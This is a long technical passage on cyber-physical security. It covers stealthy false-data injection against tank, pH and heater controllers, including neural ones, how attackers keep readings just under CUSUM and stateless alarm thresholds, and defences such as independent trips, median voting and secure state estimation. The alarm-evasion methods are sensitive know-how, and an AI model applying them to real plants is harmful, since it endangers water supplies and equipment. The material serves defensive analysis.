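*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) offers some general reassurance. It treats an error in the reading as an error in the command and proves that, under any continuous controller that meets its safety condition, a plant stays within its safe region if the errors are small enough. How small they must be depends on the controller, and that dependence is the point at issue.

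### Finding such faults

Random testing can miss connected faults. Suppose the errors in the third controller's readings are random but still within a centimetre. Once the level is slightly above 0.66 m, about a quarter of the readings fall in a faulty region. The valve is then open too far on average, but between faults it closes further as the water rises, so the level settles near 0.73 m. A tester would see that something was wrong but would not learn that the tank can overflow.

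Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, measured a similar gap. They trained a neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then falsified its reading of the pole's angle by up to 0.07 degrees at every step. In a million steps of random errors, the pole never strayed by more than about 0.07 degrees. A designed sequence of 2,500 errors of the same size moved it by 0.44 degrees, six times as far, though the pole was still nowhere near falling. The sequence excited a resonance, as well-timed pushes do with a swing. Resonance also occurs in systems without neural networks, so the sixfold difference doesn't measure the network's fragility alone.

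Wang and colleagues also developed a test that doesn't require trying out attacks. It starts with a range of readings and bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in that range. It then calculates which readings the plant could produce under those commands and the worst permitted falsification. If they all lie within the original range, no sequence of permitted false readings, however long, can drive the plant out of it. At one limit on the pole's movement, the test certified safety against errors 5.3 times as large as a method based on the Lipschitz constant could. The Lipschitz method would also fail to certify the single-fault tank as safe, because it depends on the steepest slope.

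Such methods are unnecessary when the controller has only one input. An engineer can plot the tank controller's command against the reading at 1,101 points, one for each millimetre from empty to the rim, and every faulty region shows up as a spike 5 mm wide. With fifty readings, trying only ten values of each would mean testing 10^50 combinations. The engineer could instead draw fifty plots, each varying one reading while the others stay at their normal values, but these would miss any fault that appears only when several readings change together.

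With ten inputs, such plots leave 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored because they move one input at a time (Saltelli, 2016). If all combinations form a cube, the points on the plots lie inside the largest ball that fits in it, and in ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. In fifty dimensions the share is about 1.5 × 10^−28. Varying one factor at a time is nevertheless the most popular way of testing models, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

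These percentages overstate the problem for a plant, because most combinations of readings never occur in operation. But an intruder who can write several readings can also write physically impossible combinations, unless something checks that the readings agree.

More inputs also widen the gap between random and chosen errors. Suppose fifty readings count equally in a linear rule and each is off by the same small amount. Their combined effect is fifty times that of one error if they all push the command the same way, but typically only about seven times (the square root of fifty) if their directions are random. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the same square-root relation for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies the nonlinear case. A conventional linear controller with fifty inputs would have this weakness too,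 though the effect is much easier to calculate there than in a neural network.

For networks with many inputs, engineers can replace sampling with a calculation of the states the plant could reach. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) presents a method that puts an outer bound on these states for a plant under neural control, taking measurement noise into account. The method has been applied to a model of a quadrotor drone. If the bound excludes an overflow, no chain of faults can cause one in the period covered. If it doesn't, the tank may still be safe, because the bound can be too loose.

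### An independent level trip

A float switch at 0.90 m, wired to its own shut-off valve on the inlet pipe, prevents the overflow in every version of the example. When the intruder reports 0.40 m, the water reaches the switch after 250 seconds. With the repeated faults and a permitted error of 0.01 m, the water reaches it 240 seconds after passing 0.66 m. If the shut-off valve takes ten seconds to close, the level rises by at most another centimetre. In the two versions where the water stops rising at 0.66 m, the switch never operates.

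The trip must be independent of the controller and its level sensor. If it used the controller's level reading, a constant report of 0.40 m would disable it. If it closed the inlet by sending a request to the controller, a faulty controller might not act on it. The intruder must also have no access to the switch or its valve. Keeping the tank from running dry requires a second switch near the bottom that stops the outflow.

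An ordinary high-level alarm on the controller's reading would not sound if the intruder reported 0.40 m, but it would work against the small falsification. In that attack, the level on the operators' screen is never wrong by more than a centimetre, so they can watch the tank fill. An alarm at 0.80 m would sound about 140 seconds after the level passed 0.66 m and leave them about 300 seconds to act. Fragility would be more useful to an intruder if the damage didn't show in the readings, for instance if he could wear out a valve by making it open and close constantly.

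The trip also cuts off the supply. With the inlet shut and the outflow unchanged, the tank is empty 15 minutes later. An intruder who only wants to interrupt production can therefore try to trigger the trip. This requires a permitted error of just over 25 cm with the proportional controller, but only one centimetre with the repeated faults.

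## A water-treatment testbed: what an alarm lets through

In the tank example, false readings had to stay within a centimetre of the true level. Few plants can enforce that, because they would need a second sensor that the attacker can't reach. The usual substitute is an alarm that compares each reading with a prediction. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker could do without setting off such an alarm. They used SWaT, a room-sized research plant in Singapore that purifies raw water in six stages. Their attacker could rewrite sensor readings on the way to the controller and, in the main experiments, also knew the alarm's model, test and threshold.

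### Two tests of the same residual

For a tank, the alarm's model can be plain conservation of water. With one-second steps, the predicted level is

ŷ(k+1) = y(k) + (inflow − outflow) / area

where y(k) is the last reported level, and the volumes that flow in and out each second depend on whether the valve and the pump are on. The residual is then

r(k) = |y(k) − ŷ(k)|

The stateless test raises an alarm whenever r(k) exceeds a threshold τ. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is stateful. It keeps a running total,

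S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − δ), with S(0) = 0

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ of its own, after which the total restarts from zero. Engineers set the drift term δ slightly above the average residual in normal operation, so that noise alone doesn't make the total grow.

An intruder who knows τ can report a value that differs from the prediction by τ at every step and never trigger the stateless test. Against CUSUM, his first false value can be off by τ + δ, which brings the total up to the threshold. After that, each residual can be no larger than δ, the amount the test subtracts at each step. Suppose τ is 10 mm in both tests and δ is 1 mm. The stateless test then allows an error of 10 mm every second, while CUSUM allows 11 mm in the first second and 1 mm in each second after that. Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier research on such alarms and found that the vast majority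 of it used stateless tests.

### How small errors add up

Neither test limits the difference between the reported level and the true level. The tank model predicts each level from the last reported one, so a false value that passes becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If the intruder reports 1 mm less than predicted every second, the reported level falls another millimetre below the true level each time. After 300 seconds it is 0.3 m too low, although no residual has been larger than 1 mm.

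If the model ignored the readings and only added up the flows, the intruder's false readings would not affect it, but a small error in the assumed inflow would accumulate. Designers therefore usually correct the model's estimate by some fraction of each residual, and the intruder can exploit that correction. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) analyses this design with a stateless alarm and an attacker who can write every sensor. The paper proves that the attacker can make the estimate's error grow without bound if the plant has an unstable mode. Its guaranteed bound on the error requires a plant that is stable by itself. A heated room meets this requirement, because it loses heat faster as it gets warmer, but a tank with a constant outflow does not.

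In a stable plant the error stays finite but can be large. In one of their examples, the bound on the error is 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 under attack, with the alarm threshold set just high enough to rule out false alarms. They also simulated a safety filter, a program that changes any command it calculates to be unsafe. When they designed the filter for the normal error, the attacker steered the plant out of its safe region without setting off an alarm. Designing it for the larger error kept the plant safe, though such a wide margin can worsen the plant's performance.

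### The acid pump

One stage of SWaT controls the water's acidity. When the pH reads above 7.05, the controller turns on a pump that adds hydrochloric acid, and it turns the pump off when the reading falls below 6.95. The acid takes a while to affect the reading, so the pH swings widely even in normal operation. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes, the pipes and the sensor probes.

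Urbina and colleagues began with attacks that took no account of the alarm. In one, the attacker reported a high pH so that the pump kept running, and both tests caught it. In another, he kept the pump running despite commands to stop and made it report that it had stopped, which only CUSUM caught.

They then let the attacker adapt his false readings to the alarm. He could eventually bring the pH below 5 whichever model the alarm used, but the time he needed varied. With the best model, a nonlinear one of order 100 (order is a rough measure of complexity), he needed more than five minutes. With a nonlinear model of order 50 or a linear one of order 20, he needed less than three. The paper is inconsistent about the order-50 model, since it also describes a four-minute attack in which the pH stayed above 5 with either nonlinear model.

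The extra minutes are of limited use to the operators because, by design, no alarm goes off during them. They help only if something else, such as a second pH probe that the intruder doesn't control, reveals the attack, or if a protective device stops the pump.

### The tank

SWaT also has a tank that the controller fills from 0.5 m to 0.8 m and that overflows at 1.1 m. To cause an overflow, the intruder makes the reported level rise more slowly than the water. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, so the water has to reach 1.1 m by then. It has to rise 0.6 m while the reported level rises 0.3 m, so the intruder has to hide half of the rise.

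A longer account of the same work, *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016), compares several versions of this attack. A sudden false drop in the reported water level, from 0.5 m to 0.1 m, started the filling but set off the stateless alarm. A reported level that rose too slowly passed the stateless test, and the tank overflowed, though CUSUM caught the attack. When the attacker falsified the level by little enough to get past CUSUM as well, the water could no longer reach 1.1 m.

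Urbina and colleagues then tried 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, against a range of thresholds. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented one at a threshold that caused about one false alarm every 170 minutes. They estimated this interval from eight hours of operation without attacks, so it is based on about three false alarms.

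The protection also depends on how long the attack lasts. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker with unlimited time might increase the deviation without bound. In their tank experiments, the attack ended when the reported water level reached 0.8 m. The CUSUM formula would not stop an attacker from maintaining the existing error while the tank emptied and adding to it during the next filling.

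### Scoring an alarm by the damage it allows

Security researchers usually score an alarm by the share of attacks it detects. That number says little here, because CUSUM detected all of the crude attacks and, by construction, none of the adaptive ones. Urbina and colleagues propose plotting two other quantities against each other. One is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. The other is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate as

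E[T_fa] ≈ T_E / n_FA

where T_E is the length of a period without attacks and n_FA is the number of false alarms in it. Lowering the threshold reduces the possible damage but brings false alarms closer together. One alarm is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

They prefer this to a false-alarm rate because rates can mislead. A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a test run every second would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

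A small testbed can't show how often alarms would go off in a large plant, so the researchers also recorded the network traffic of a large US water facility. They could not attack the facility, so they inserted false values into the recording. This shows how far a reported value can stray from the real one without raising an alarm, but not how the plant would have responded. CUSUM again allowed smaller falsifications than the stateless test, as it did in a simulated power grid.

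The researchers first predicted each signal from its own past values. For one signal, they then added the most closely correlated signal to the model, which further limited how far an attacker who controlled only one of the two could falsify it without raising an alarm. The two signals had a correlation of 0.9996, among the highest in the data, so the effect would probably be smaller for a typical signal. An attacker who controlled both could also keep them consistent with each other.

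The facility had 106 field controllers. If each had a single alarm that went off falsely every 170 minutes, the staff would face about 900 false alarms a day. A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable for one tank may therefore be unworkable for a whole plant, and operators who raise the thresholds to reduce false alarms also let an intruder alter readings more without setting off an alarm.

### Worst cases in later work

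In *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems* (2023), Gualandi and Papadopoulos define an alarm's "transparency" as the most damage an attacker can do undetected, divided by the most possible with no alarm. They simulated a weight on a damped spring with a CUSUM alarm and an attacker who could write every sensor. When false alarms were more than 7.5 seconds apart on average, transparency was over 20%. Lowering it to 10% required false alarms less than 3 seconds apart.

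These alarms are too frequent for anyone to respond to each one, so a second monitor would have to check whether their number was normal. An attacker can then avoid notice by setting off alarms at the usual rate. In the simulation, this increased the displacement the attacker could cause by about 7%, from 14.4 to 15.45.

They also varied the actuator's strength. With a weak actuator, the attacker kept nearly all of his impact, because the actuator's limits already restricted him more than the alarm did. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on actuator limits. When an alarm barely restricts an attacker, adversarial-example fragility can add little to his impact.

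Any alarm of this kind lets some damage through. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) assumes that every detector setting leaves some attacks undetected, and proposes choosing the setting that minimises the harm they can do. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) reports that CUSUM often misses attackers who cancel the visible effects of their interference, and that a detector that looks for slow changes in the pattern of readings did better. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) reviews the mathematics, including an upper bound on the damage to a plant with a CUSUM test on every sensor.

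Changing the controller can help too. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) considers different internal forms of one controller that all have the same effect on the plant in normal operation. It selects the form that minimizes the range of plant states an undetected attacker can reach. Controllers that are equivalent in normal operation can therefore respond differently to falsified readings, even if none of them is a neural network.

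### On/off control and the limits of sensitivity

Both SWaT loops used simple on/off control, so an intruder could do serious damage undetected without a neural network. He could make the water acidic enough to ruin the membranes within minutes, and he could flood the tank if the alarm was stateless.

An on/off controller is as locally sensitive as a controller can be. When the pump is off and the pH reading is just below 7.05, the slightest increase turns the pump fully on, so the controller has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet if false readings had to stay within a centimetre of the true level, the SWaT tank would fill to only about 0.81 m instead of 0.80 m. The intruder's power came from how far he could move the reported level from the true one, not from the controller's sensitivity.

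The same is largely true of the three controllers in the constructed tank. Suppose the alarm now allows each reading to differ from its prediction by 1 mm a second, and each prediction starts from the last reading. The results are quite different from those under a fixed limit:

| Controller | Readings within 1 cm of the true level | Readings within 1 mm of each second's prediction |
|---|---|---|
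| Proportional | Level stops at 0.66 m | Overflow after about 11 minutes |
| One faulty region | Level stops at 0.66 m | Overflow after about 8.5 minutes |
| Faulty regions every 0.02 m | Overflow after about 17 minutes | Overflow after about 8 minutes |

With the proportional controller, the intruder reports a water level 1 mm below the predicted one every second, and the valve opens gradually. With either learned controller, the intruder first nudges the reading up into a faulty region, which opens the valve fully, and then holds the reading there while the water rises. Whether the faulty regions connect no longer matters, because the reported level doesn't have to follow the actual level from one to the next.

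The intruder can flood the tank without exploiting fragility, but exploiting it saves him about three minutes and makes the attack look more normal. The water level in the proportional controller's tank appears to fall to about 0.42 m, which could set off a low-level alarm, while the levels in the other two appear to stay within 5 cm of the setpoint.

Even this advantage depends on a loose alarm limit. In the example, the alarm allows 1 mm a second, which happens to equal the speed at which a fully open valve raises the water, so the intruder can hold the reported level still. If the alarm allowed only 0.1 mm a second, the proportional controller's tank would overflow after about 79 minutes. The faults would not speed up the attack, because the intruder could not raise the reading far enough to reach the single fault, or use the repeated faults to keep the valve fully open.

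## A heater experiment: how controllers amplify small falsifications

The SWaT loops switched a pump or a valve on and off. Many other controllers adjust power continuously, based on a running estimate of the plant's condition, and false readings that get past the alarm can corrupt that estimate. Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) measured the resulting harm in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, using as their plant a small teaching device with two electric heaters, each with its own temperature sensor. The heaters stand close enough to warm each other, and the controller had to hold both at 40 °C in a room at 21 °C. Neither of the controllers they tested was a neural network, so the results give a baseline for judging a learned one.

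### Two controllers and a well-informed attacker

Both controllers read each sensor every second. A Kalman filter estimated the temperatures by correcting a model's prediction with the latest readings, and a linear rule set the heater power from that estimate. The second controller also had integral action, so it accumulated the difference between the readings and 40 °C.

The attacker could read and replace both sensors' values. He knew the models of the plant and the controller, the noise levels the designers had assumed, the alarm's type and threshold, and the usual spread of the residuals. He did not know the current values inside the controller and the alarm, so he had to infer them first to stay below the threshold. The SWaT experiments had left out this step.

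This was easy against the controller without integral action. Old readings soon stop affecting that controller's estimate, so an attacker can run a copy of it on the intercepted readings, and the copy's estimate will match within minutes, whatever values he starts from. After five minutes of listening, his error was less than a ten-millionth. For another two minutes he sent mild falsifications to work out the alarm's internal state, and then he attacked for half an hour.

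When the controller used integral action, the attacker listened for half an hour and still did not have an accurate estimate of its accumulated error. That sum includes every error from before he broke in, and the effect of those errors on it doesn't fade. In theory he could infer the sum from the plant's behaviour, but only with an exact model and exact knowledge of the noise, which nobody has for a real device.

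The table shows all four attacks. The stateful alarm here used a smoothed average of the residuals instead of a cumulative sum.

| Controller and alarm | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Did the attack trigger the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integral action, stateful | 4.79 °C | 3.64 °C | No |
| Integral action, stateful | 9.13 °C | 14.06 °C | Yes |
| No integral action, stateless | 16.79 °C | about 18.1 °C | No |
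| No integral action, stateless, with added noise | 18.28 °C | about 17.8 °C | Yes |

### From a sixth of a degree to several degrees

The stateful alarm updates a smoothed residual s every second by

s(k+1) = 0.2·r(k) + 0.8·s(k)

where r is the residual divided by its usual standard deviation. The alarm goes off when 9·s² exceeds 4.3918, the factor 9 being (2 − 0.2)/0.2. If r is constant, s approaches the same value, so the largest lasting residual that the alarm allows is

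√(4.3918 / 9) ≈ 0.70 standard deviations

The attack concentrated on the first sensor, where the residual had a variance of 0.0555, so its standard deviation was 0.236 °C and the limit was about 0.165 °C. The heater warmed by 3.64 °C, which is 22 times the limit, and the predicted rise was 29 times the limit.

Umsonst and Sandberg do not calculate this ratio, but their figures for the stateless alarm agree with it. That alarm's threshold of 5.9915 allows a residual of up to √5.9915 ≈ 2.45 standard deviations, or 0.577 °C, on the first sensor. The predicted rise of 16.79 °C is again 29 times this limit, as expected if the loop is linear.

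Small errors add up here, as they do in the SWaT tank. Each reading below the prediction makes the Kalman filter lower its temperature estimate a little, and the model only slowly brings the estimate back towards the temperature that the heater power implies. In the linear model, an excess temperature shared by both heaters shrinks by about 1% a second, so a correction repeated every second can build up to nearly a hundred times its size. The estimate ends up several degrees too low, so the controller adds power.

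The final false reading must have been wrong by more than 3.64 °C, not by a sixth of a degree. The heater was 3.64 °C above its normal temperature, but this controller supplies extra power only when its estimate is below normal. The temperature therefore moved by less than the error in the reading, so the controller did not amplify that error.

The harm again came from how far the false reading could differ from the true one, not from a sensitive controller. If a second sensor had limited the difference to 0.165 °C, a constant error of that size would have warmed the heater by less than 0.165 °C.

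### What integral action changed

Integral action nearly doubled the predicted rise, to about 63 times the lasting residual that the alarm allowed on the second sensor. This time, the second sensor was the attacker's better target. Both controllers used the same filter, and in the linear model the estimation error depends only on the plant, the filter and the residuals. The same residuals therefore cause the same error in both estimates, and the difference in the predicted rise comes from how the controllers respond to that error.

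A lasting error in a reading works like a change of setpoint. With proportional control and a loop gain of K, an error of b eventually moves the true value by

b·K / (1 + K)

At a gain of 5, for example, the plant follows 83% of the error. With integral action it follows all of it.

The measured rise of 14.06 °C was larger than predicted, partly because the second heater had already warmed by about 2.5 °C during the two-minute preparation. The alarm went off during the preparation and kept going off afterwards. Umsonst and Sandberg conclude that integral action can protect a plant, but that it makes the attack worse if the attacker learns the controller's internal state some other way.

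The protection may be weaker than this result suggests. Both alarms were set to give one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, if the residuals follow a normal distribution. An operator would therefore expect about six false alarms every two minutes and could easily overlook a few alarms caused by an attack. The attacker also made no allowance for error in his estimate of the residual. While he was listening, that error was at most 0.05 standard deviations, compared with the 0.70 that the alarm allowed. A more cautious attacker might have stayed below the threshold by accepting a smaller rise, though his error could have grown once the heaters warmed up and the linear model became less accurate.

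*On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) gives another, theoretical reason for caution. It studies loops with one or more integrators, either in the plant or in the controller. It assumes that an alarm compares the controller's commands with their normal course, and that the controller's response to a brief input never changes sign. With q integrators in the loop, a falsification can grow as fast as the q-th power of time while the commands stay within a fixed distance of normal. With a single integrator, a reading could therefore drift steadily further from the truth while the commands still looked nearly normal.

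### The power-grid comparison

Urbina and colleagues also compared proportional with proportional-integral control in a simulation of a power grid that has to stay at 60 Hz. They write that attacks on sensors had the same long-term effect under both. Umsonst and Sandberg nevertheless cite the study as evidence that integral action makes sensor attacks worse.

The two studies may have measured different things. Urbina and colleagues generally define an attack's impact as the largest distance between the true value and the reported one. In the heater's linear model, that distance doesn't depend on the control rule, so both controllers would score the same. Umsonst and Sandberg measured how far the plant moved from its normal state, which does depend on the rule. If the grid simulation used the first measure, the results are compatible. They would also be compatible if the simulated proportional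 controller had a high gain, because it would then follow nearly all of a lasting error. Both explanations are inferences from the equations. The phrase "long-term" also allows for a temporary difference between the controllers.

In the grid simulation, the controllers did differ clearly when the attacker falsified commands instead of readings. Proportional control left the frequency well away from 60 Hz. Integral action brought it back, because the controller still received true readings and kept compensating until the attacker had to stop interfering to stay hidden. The temporary deviation could still be large, and Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. Because integral action drives the reading to the setpoint, it helps against false commands but hurts against false readings.

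### Changing the alarm or adding noise

Replacing the stateful alarm with a stateless one raised the measured temperature increase from 3.64 to about 18.1 °C, although both alarms were set to the same false-alarm rate. Random errors partly cancel in the stateful alarm's smoothed average, so a small lasting residual stands out. The stateless alarm has to allow for the noise in each reading.

*Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Umsonst, 2019) had found the same ranking in calculations for two systems of connected water tanks. The stateless alarm allowed the most harm from attacks lasting 100 steps. The smoothed average did better than a cumulative sum when it gave older residuals enough weight, but its advantage shrank as false alarms became rarer.

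The heater results come from very strict alarms. If the residuals were normal and independent, a stateless alarm that gave a false alarm only every 170 minutes, the interval that Urbina and colleagues estimated for the SWaT tank, would need a threshold of

2·ln(10,200) ≈ 18.5

instead of 5.99. The permitted residual would be 1.75 times as large, and the predicted rise would be about 29 °C instead of 17. Few operators would put up with an alarm every 20 seconds, so the less harmful figures are also the less realistic ones.

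Even the undetected attacks left traces. During the main attack on the controller without integral action, the alarm's statistic settled at a constant value just at the threshold, and Umsonst and Sandberg point out that a graph of it would make anyone suspicious. The lack of alarms was also odd, since a false alarm was expected every 20 seconds, or about 90 times in half an hour.

They also tried to expose the attacker by adding random noise to the controller's internal estimate. He knew how strong the noise was but not its value at any moment, so he could no longer match the estimate exactly. The noise made the heater power slightly less steady but hardly changed the temperatures. When he attacked as if his estimate were perfect, the alarm's statistic crossed the threshold almost at once and then averaged 6.34, compared with the roughly 2 expected in normal operation. The attack would have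 been hard to mistake for the usual false alarms.

Even so, the heater warmed by nearly 18 °C in 15 minutes. The noise reveals the attack but doesn't limit it, so a person or an automatic trip has to respond. Umsonst and Sandberg did not test an attacker who left a margin, either here or with integral action.

### Calculating the worst case

The predictions in the table answer a general question: over all sequences of residuals that stay below the alarm threshold, what is the largest change an attacker can cause in the plant's state? For a linear loop with one sensor, the change in temperature at the end of an attack lasting N steps is

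t₁·r(1) + t₂·r(2) + … + t_N·r(N)

where t_k is the effect on the final temperature of one unit of residual at step k. Engineers can calculate every t_k from the model. With a stateless alarm that goes off when r² exceeds J, the worst case is simply

√J · (|t₁| + |t₂| + … + |t_N|)

since each residual can be as large as √J in whichever direction does more harm.

A stateful alarm links the residuals to each other, so there is no such simple formula, but the problem is still convex. Any weighted average of two permitted sequences is also permitted, and the final temperature is a linear function of the sequence, so a search can't get stuck on a sequence that is only better than its neighbours. Umsonst proves that solving one convex problem for each variable in the plant's state, of which the heater model has four, gives the true maximum for the stateless alarm, the cumulative sum and the smoothed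 average.

The calculated worst case is exact for the model but only approximate for the plant. Without integral action, the measured temperature rise was 24% below the prediction when the alarm was stateful and about 8% above it when the alarm was stateless. With integral action, the rise was about 27% above the prediction, even after subtracting the warming during the preparation. An engineer who relied on the calculated worst case would need a margin for such errors.

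### Why a neural controller is harder to assess

With a neural controller, the final temperature is generally no longer a linear function of the residuals. The effect of a residual at one step depends on the residuals at other steps, because they determine which part of the network's curve the controller is on. Finding the most damaging attack is then generally not a convex problem, so a search may stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a much more damaging one exists.

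The constructed tank with one faulty region shows how this can happen. Under the alarm limit of 1 mm a second, the 8.5-minute attack first raises the reading, which closes the valve further until the reading enters the faulty region. A search that starts from true readings and makes small improvements would lower the reading instead, because that opens the valve immediately. It would find the 11-minute attack and miss the faster one.

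Even one simple nonlinearity, such as a limit on an actuator's force, makes the search for a damaging attack harder. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos simulated a weight on a spring under linear control and compared two ways of including this limit. The first allowed only attacks that kept the controller's requests within the force the actuator could supply. The second let the controller request any force, and the actuator supplied what it could. The second produced a more damaging attack, but only when the attack lasted 300 steps or more. They allowed up to 10,000 seconds of computing for each search and found that still longer attacks took extremely long to calculate.

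They also tested a falsification that grows exponentially, which earlier studies had considered one of the most effective. In attacks of fewer than 60 steps, it was as damaging as the best attack their search found. In longer attacks, its impact was orders of magnitude smaller. Anyone who had tested the spring with only this standard attack would have badly underestimated the danger from longer attacks.

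An actuator limit adds two kinks to an otherwise straight response. Many neural networks are built from units that each add one kink, so a network with 100 such units adds up to 100 kinks per step, or up to 180,000 over a half-hour attack with one-second steps. Most of them will make little difference in practice, but an exact search must account for them.

For such controllers, engineers can bound the worst-case damage from below and above. Any attack that a search finds gives a lower bound, and methods such as the one by Wang and colleagues give an upper bound without trying out attacks. For a linear loop, the convex calculation makes the two bounds equal, but for a neural controller they may be far apart. Fragility can add risk within that gap if a steep region lets a hidden attacker do more damage than the tests found. But the gap only means that the worst case is unknown, and the neural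 controller may be no more dangerous than the linear one it replaced.

A nonlinear control loop can also be vulnerable without being fragile. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) uses a stricter definition of stealth, under which no alarm could do better than a random guess. It shows that an attacker with complete knowledge can still cause significant harm if two conditions hold. Small differences in the plant's starting state must grow over time without control, and they must die out exponentially with control. These conditions concern stability rather than how steeply the command changes with the readings, so a smooth, well-designed controller on an unstable plant can satisfy both.

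## When only some sensors are compromised

The heater's attacker could replace both sensors' readings. In a large plant, an attacker may control only a few channels but can report anything on those. The harm they can do then depends on how the plant uses the readings they can't change.

### Three transmitters on one tank

Suppose the constructed tank has three level transmitters, and the controller uses the median of their readings. The true level is 0.650 m. Two uncompromised transmitters read 0.648 m and 0.652 m, and the intruder controls the third. A report below 0.648 m makes the median 0.648 m, a report above 0.652 m makes it 0.652 m, and a report in between becomes the median. Whatever he writes, the controller receives a value within 2 mm of the true level.

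With the proportional controller, the attacker can raise the water by 2 mm. He can write any value to one channel, but the median limits the resulting error to a small range, so the controller's response to small errors matters again. If the controller has faulty regions every 20 mm, he needs a 20 mm range of possible readings to flood the tank from its normal level, and the uncompromised transmitters limit him to 4 mm. He could still flood the tank if the controller's faults began just above the setpoint and lay within 4 mm of each other, though ordinary noise would probably expose such a controller much earlier.

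The range of values the attacker can choose from is exactly as wide as the gap between the two honest transmitters' readings. He can't widen that gap himself, but if one honest transmitter drifts by 2 cm and nobody recalibrates it, he has the range that the repeated faults require.

Averaging the three readings would protect the tank less well. If the intruder reports 0 m, the average is two-thirds of the true level, and the proportional controller keeps filling until the average reaches 0.65 m. The water would rise towards 0.975 m, which is below the rim but high enough to trigger the float switch at 0.90 m.

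With two compromised transmitters, the median gives no protection. If both report 0.40 m, the median is 0.40 m, the valve opens fully, and the tank overflows after 450 seconds, as it did with a single unprotected sensor. An operator who compares the three readings will see that two agree and may blame the transmitter that is correct. A program that discards outliers would also discard the correct reading.

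More generally, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings as long as the intruder controls fewer than half of the transmitters. This assumes that he has to compromise each transmitter separately. If all three send their readings through one network switch, an intruder who controls the switch controls all three readings.

### How many corrupted sensors a plant can tolerate

Few plants have three transmitters for every quantity, but sensors that measure different quantities can also check each other, because the same physics connects them. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how far this can go. Their problem, known as secure state estimation, is to recover the true state of a plant when an attacker has replaced some readings with arbitrary values and nobody knows which ones.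 They use a linear model,

x(t+1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x lists the true quantities, A describes how they change in one time step, and C describes what each sensor measures. The falsification e is zero for uncompromised sensors and can take any value for compromised ones. The first equation can also include known commands to the plant without changing the results.

An estimator can always recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if, and only if, more than 2q sensors respond to every possible difference between two starting states. Written out for T time steps, the condition is that for every nonzero z,

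|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

where supp lists the sensors with a nonzero response and the bars count them.

To see why the number is 2q, suppose that states a and b would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. The plant is in state a, and the attacker makes q of those sensors report what they would in state b. The data would be the same if the plant were in state b and the attacker had made the other q sensors report what they would in state a, so no estimator can tell the two cases apart.

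With q = 0, the condition is that any difference in state must eventually affect at least one sensor. Engineers call this observability. For larger q, the plant must remain observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed.

Take two tanks, one above the other. In each time step, the upper tank loses a tenth of its level to the lower one, and the lower tank loses a tenth of its own:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9·x₁(t)

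x₂(t+1) = 0.1·x₁(t) + 0.9·x₂(t)

A sensor on the lower tank responds to both levels, because water from the upper tank reaches it one step later. A sensor on the upper tank never responds to the lower level. This gives some surprising results:

| Sensors on the upper tank | Sensors on the lower tank | Corrupted sensors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 |

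Four sensors, two on each tank, tolerate no corruption, because if the two on the lower tank disagree, there is no way to tell which is right. Three sensors on the lower tank tolerate one corrupted sensor. None of them measures the upper tank directly, but its level can be calculated from successive lower levels. If the lower level is 0.50 m and then 0.53 m, the upper level must have been (0.53 − 0.9·0.50)/0.1 = 0.80 m.

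Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate is always less than half of its p sensors. For almost all linear systems, it equals the largest whole number below p/2. "Almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and real plants can easily be exceptions because many of their sensors don't respond to many of their quantities. The six-sensor arrangement in the table is an exception because it tolerates one corrupted sensor rather than two.

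They assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, since taking over a new one usually takes longer than making an estimate. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) drops this assumption and proves that the maximum stays the same even if the attacker can switch sensors between steps.

### From the estimate to the command

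The best possible estimator looks for the state that explains the readings with the fewest corrupted sensors. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Even calculating how many corrupted sensors a plant with p sensors can tolerate may require checking 2^p groups of sensors, or about 2.2 trillion when p is 41.

Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster, convex method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of corrupt sensors. For several transmitters on one tank at a single moment, it chooses the level x that minimises

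|y₁ − x| + |y₂ − x| + |y₃ − x|

and the answer is the median. In other plants, the fast method may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the exact one. To tolerate q, it needs any q sensors to respond less in total than all the others, so a few very responsive sensors can spoil it.

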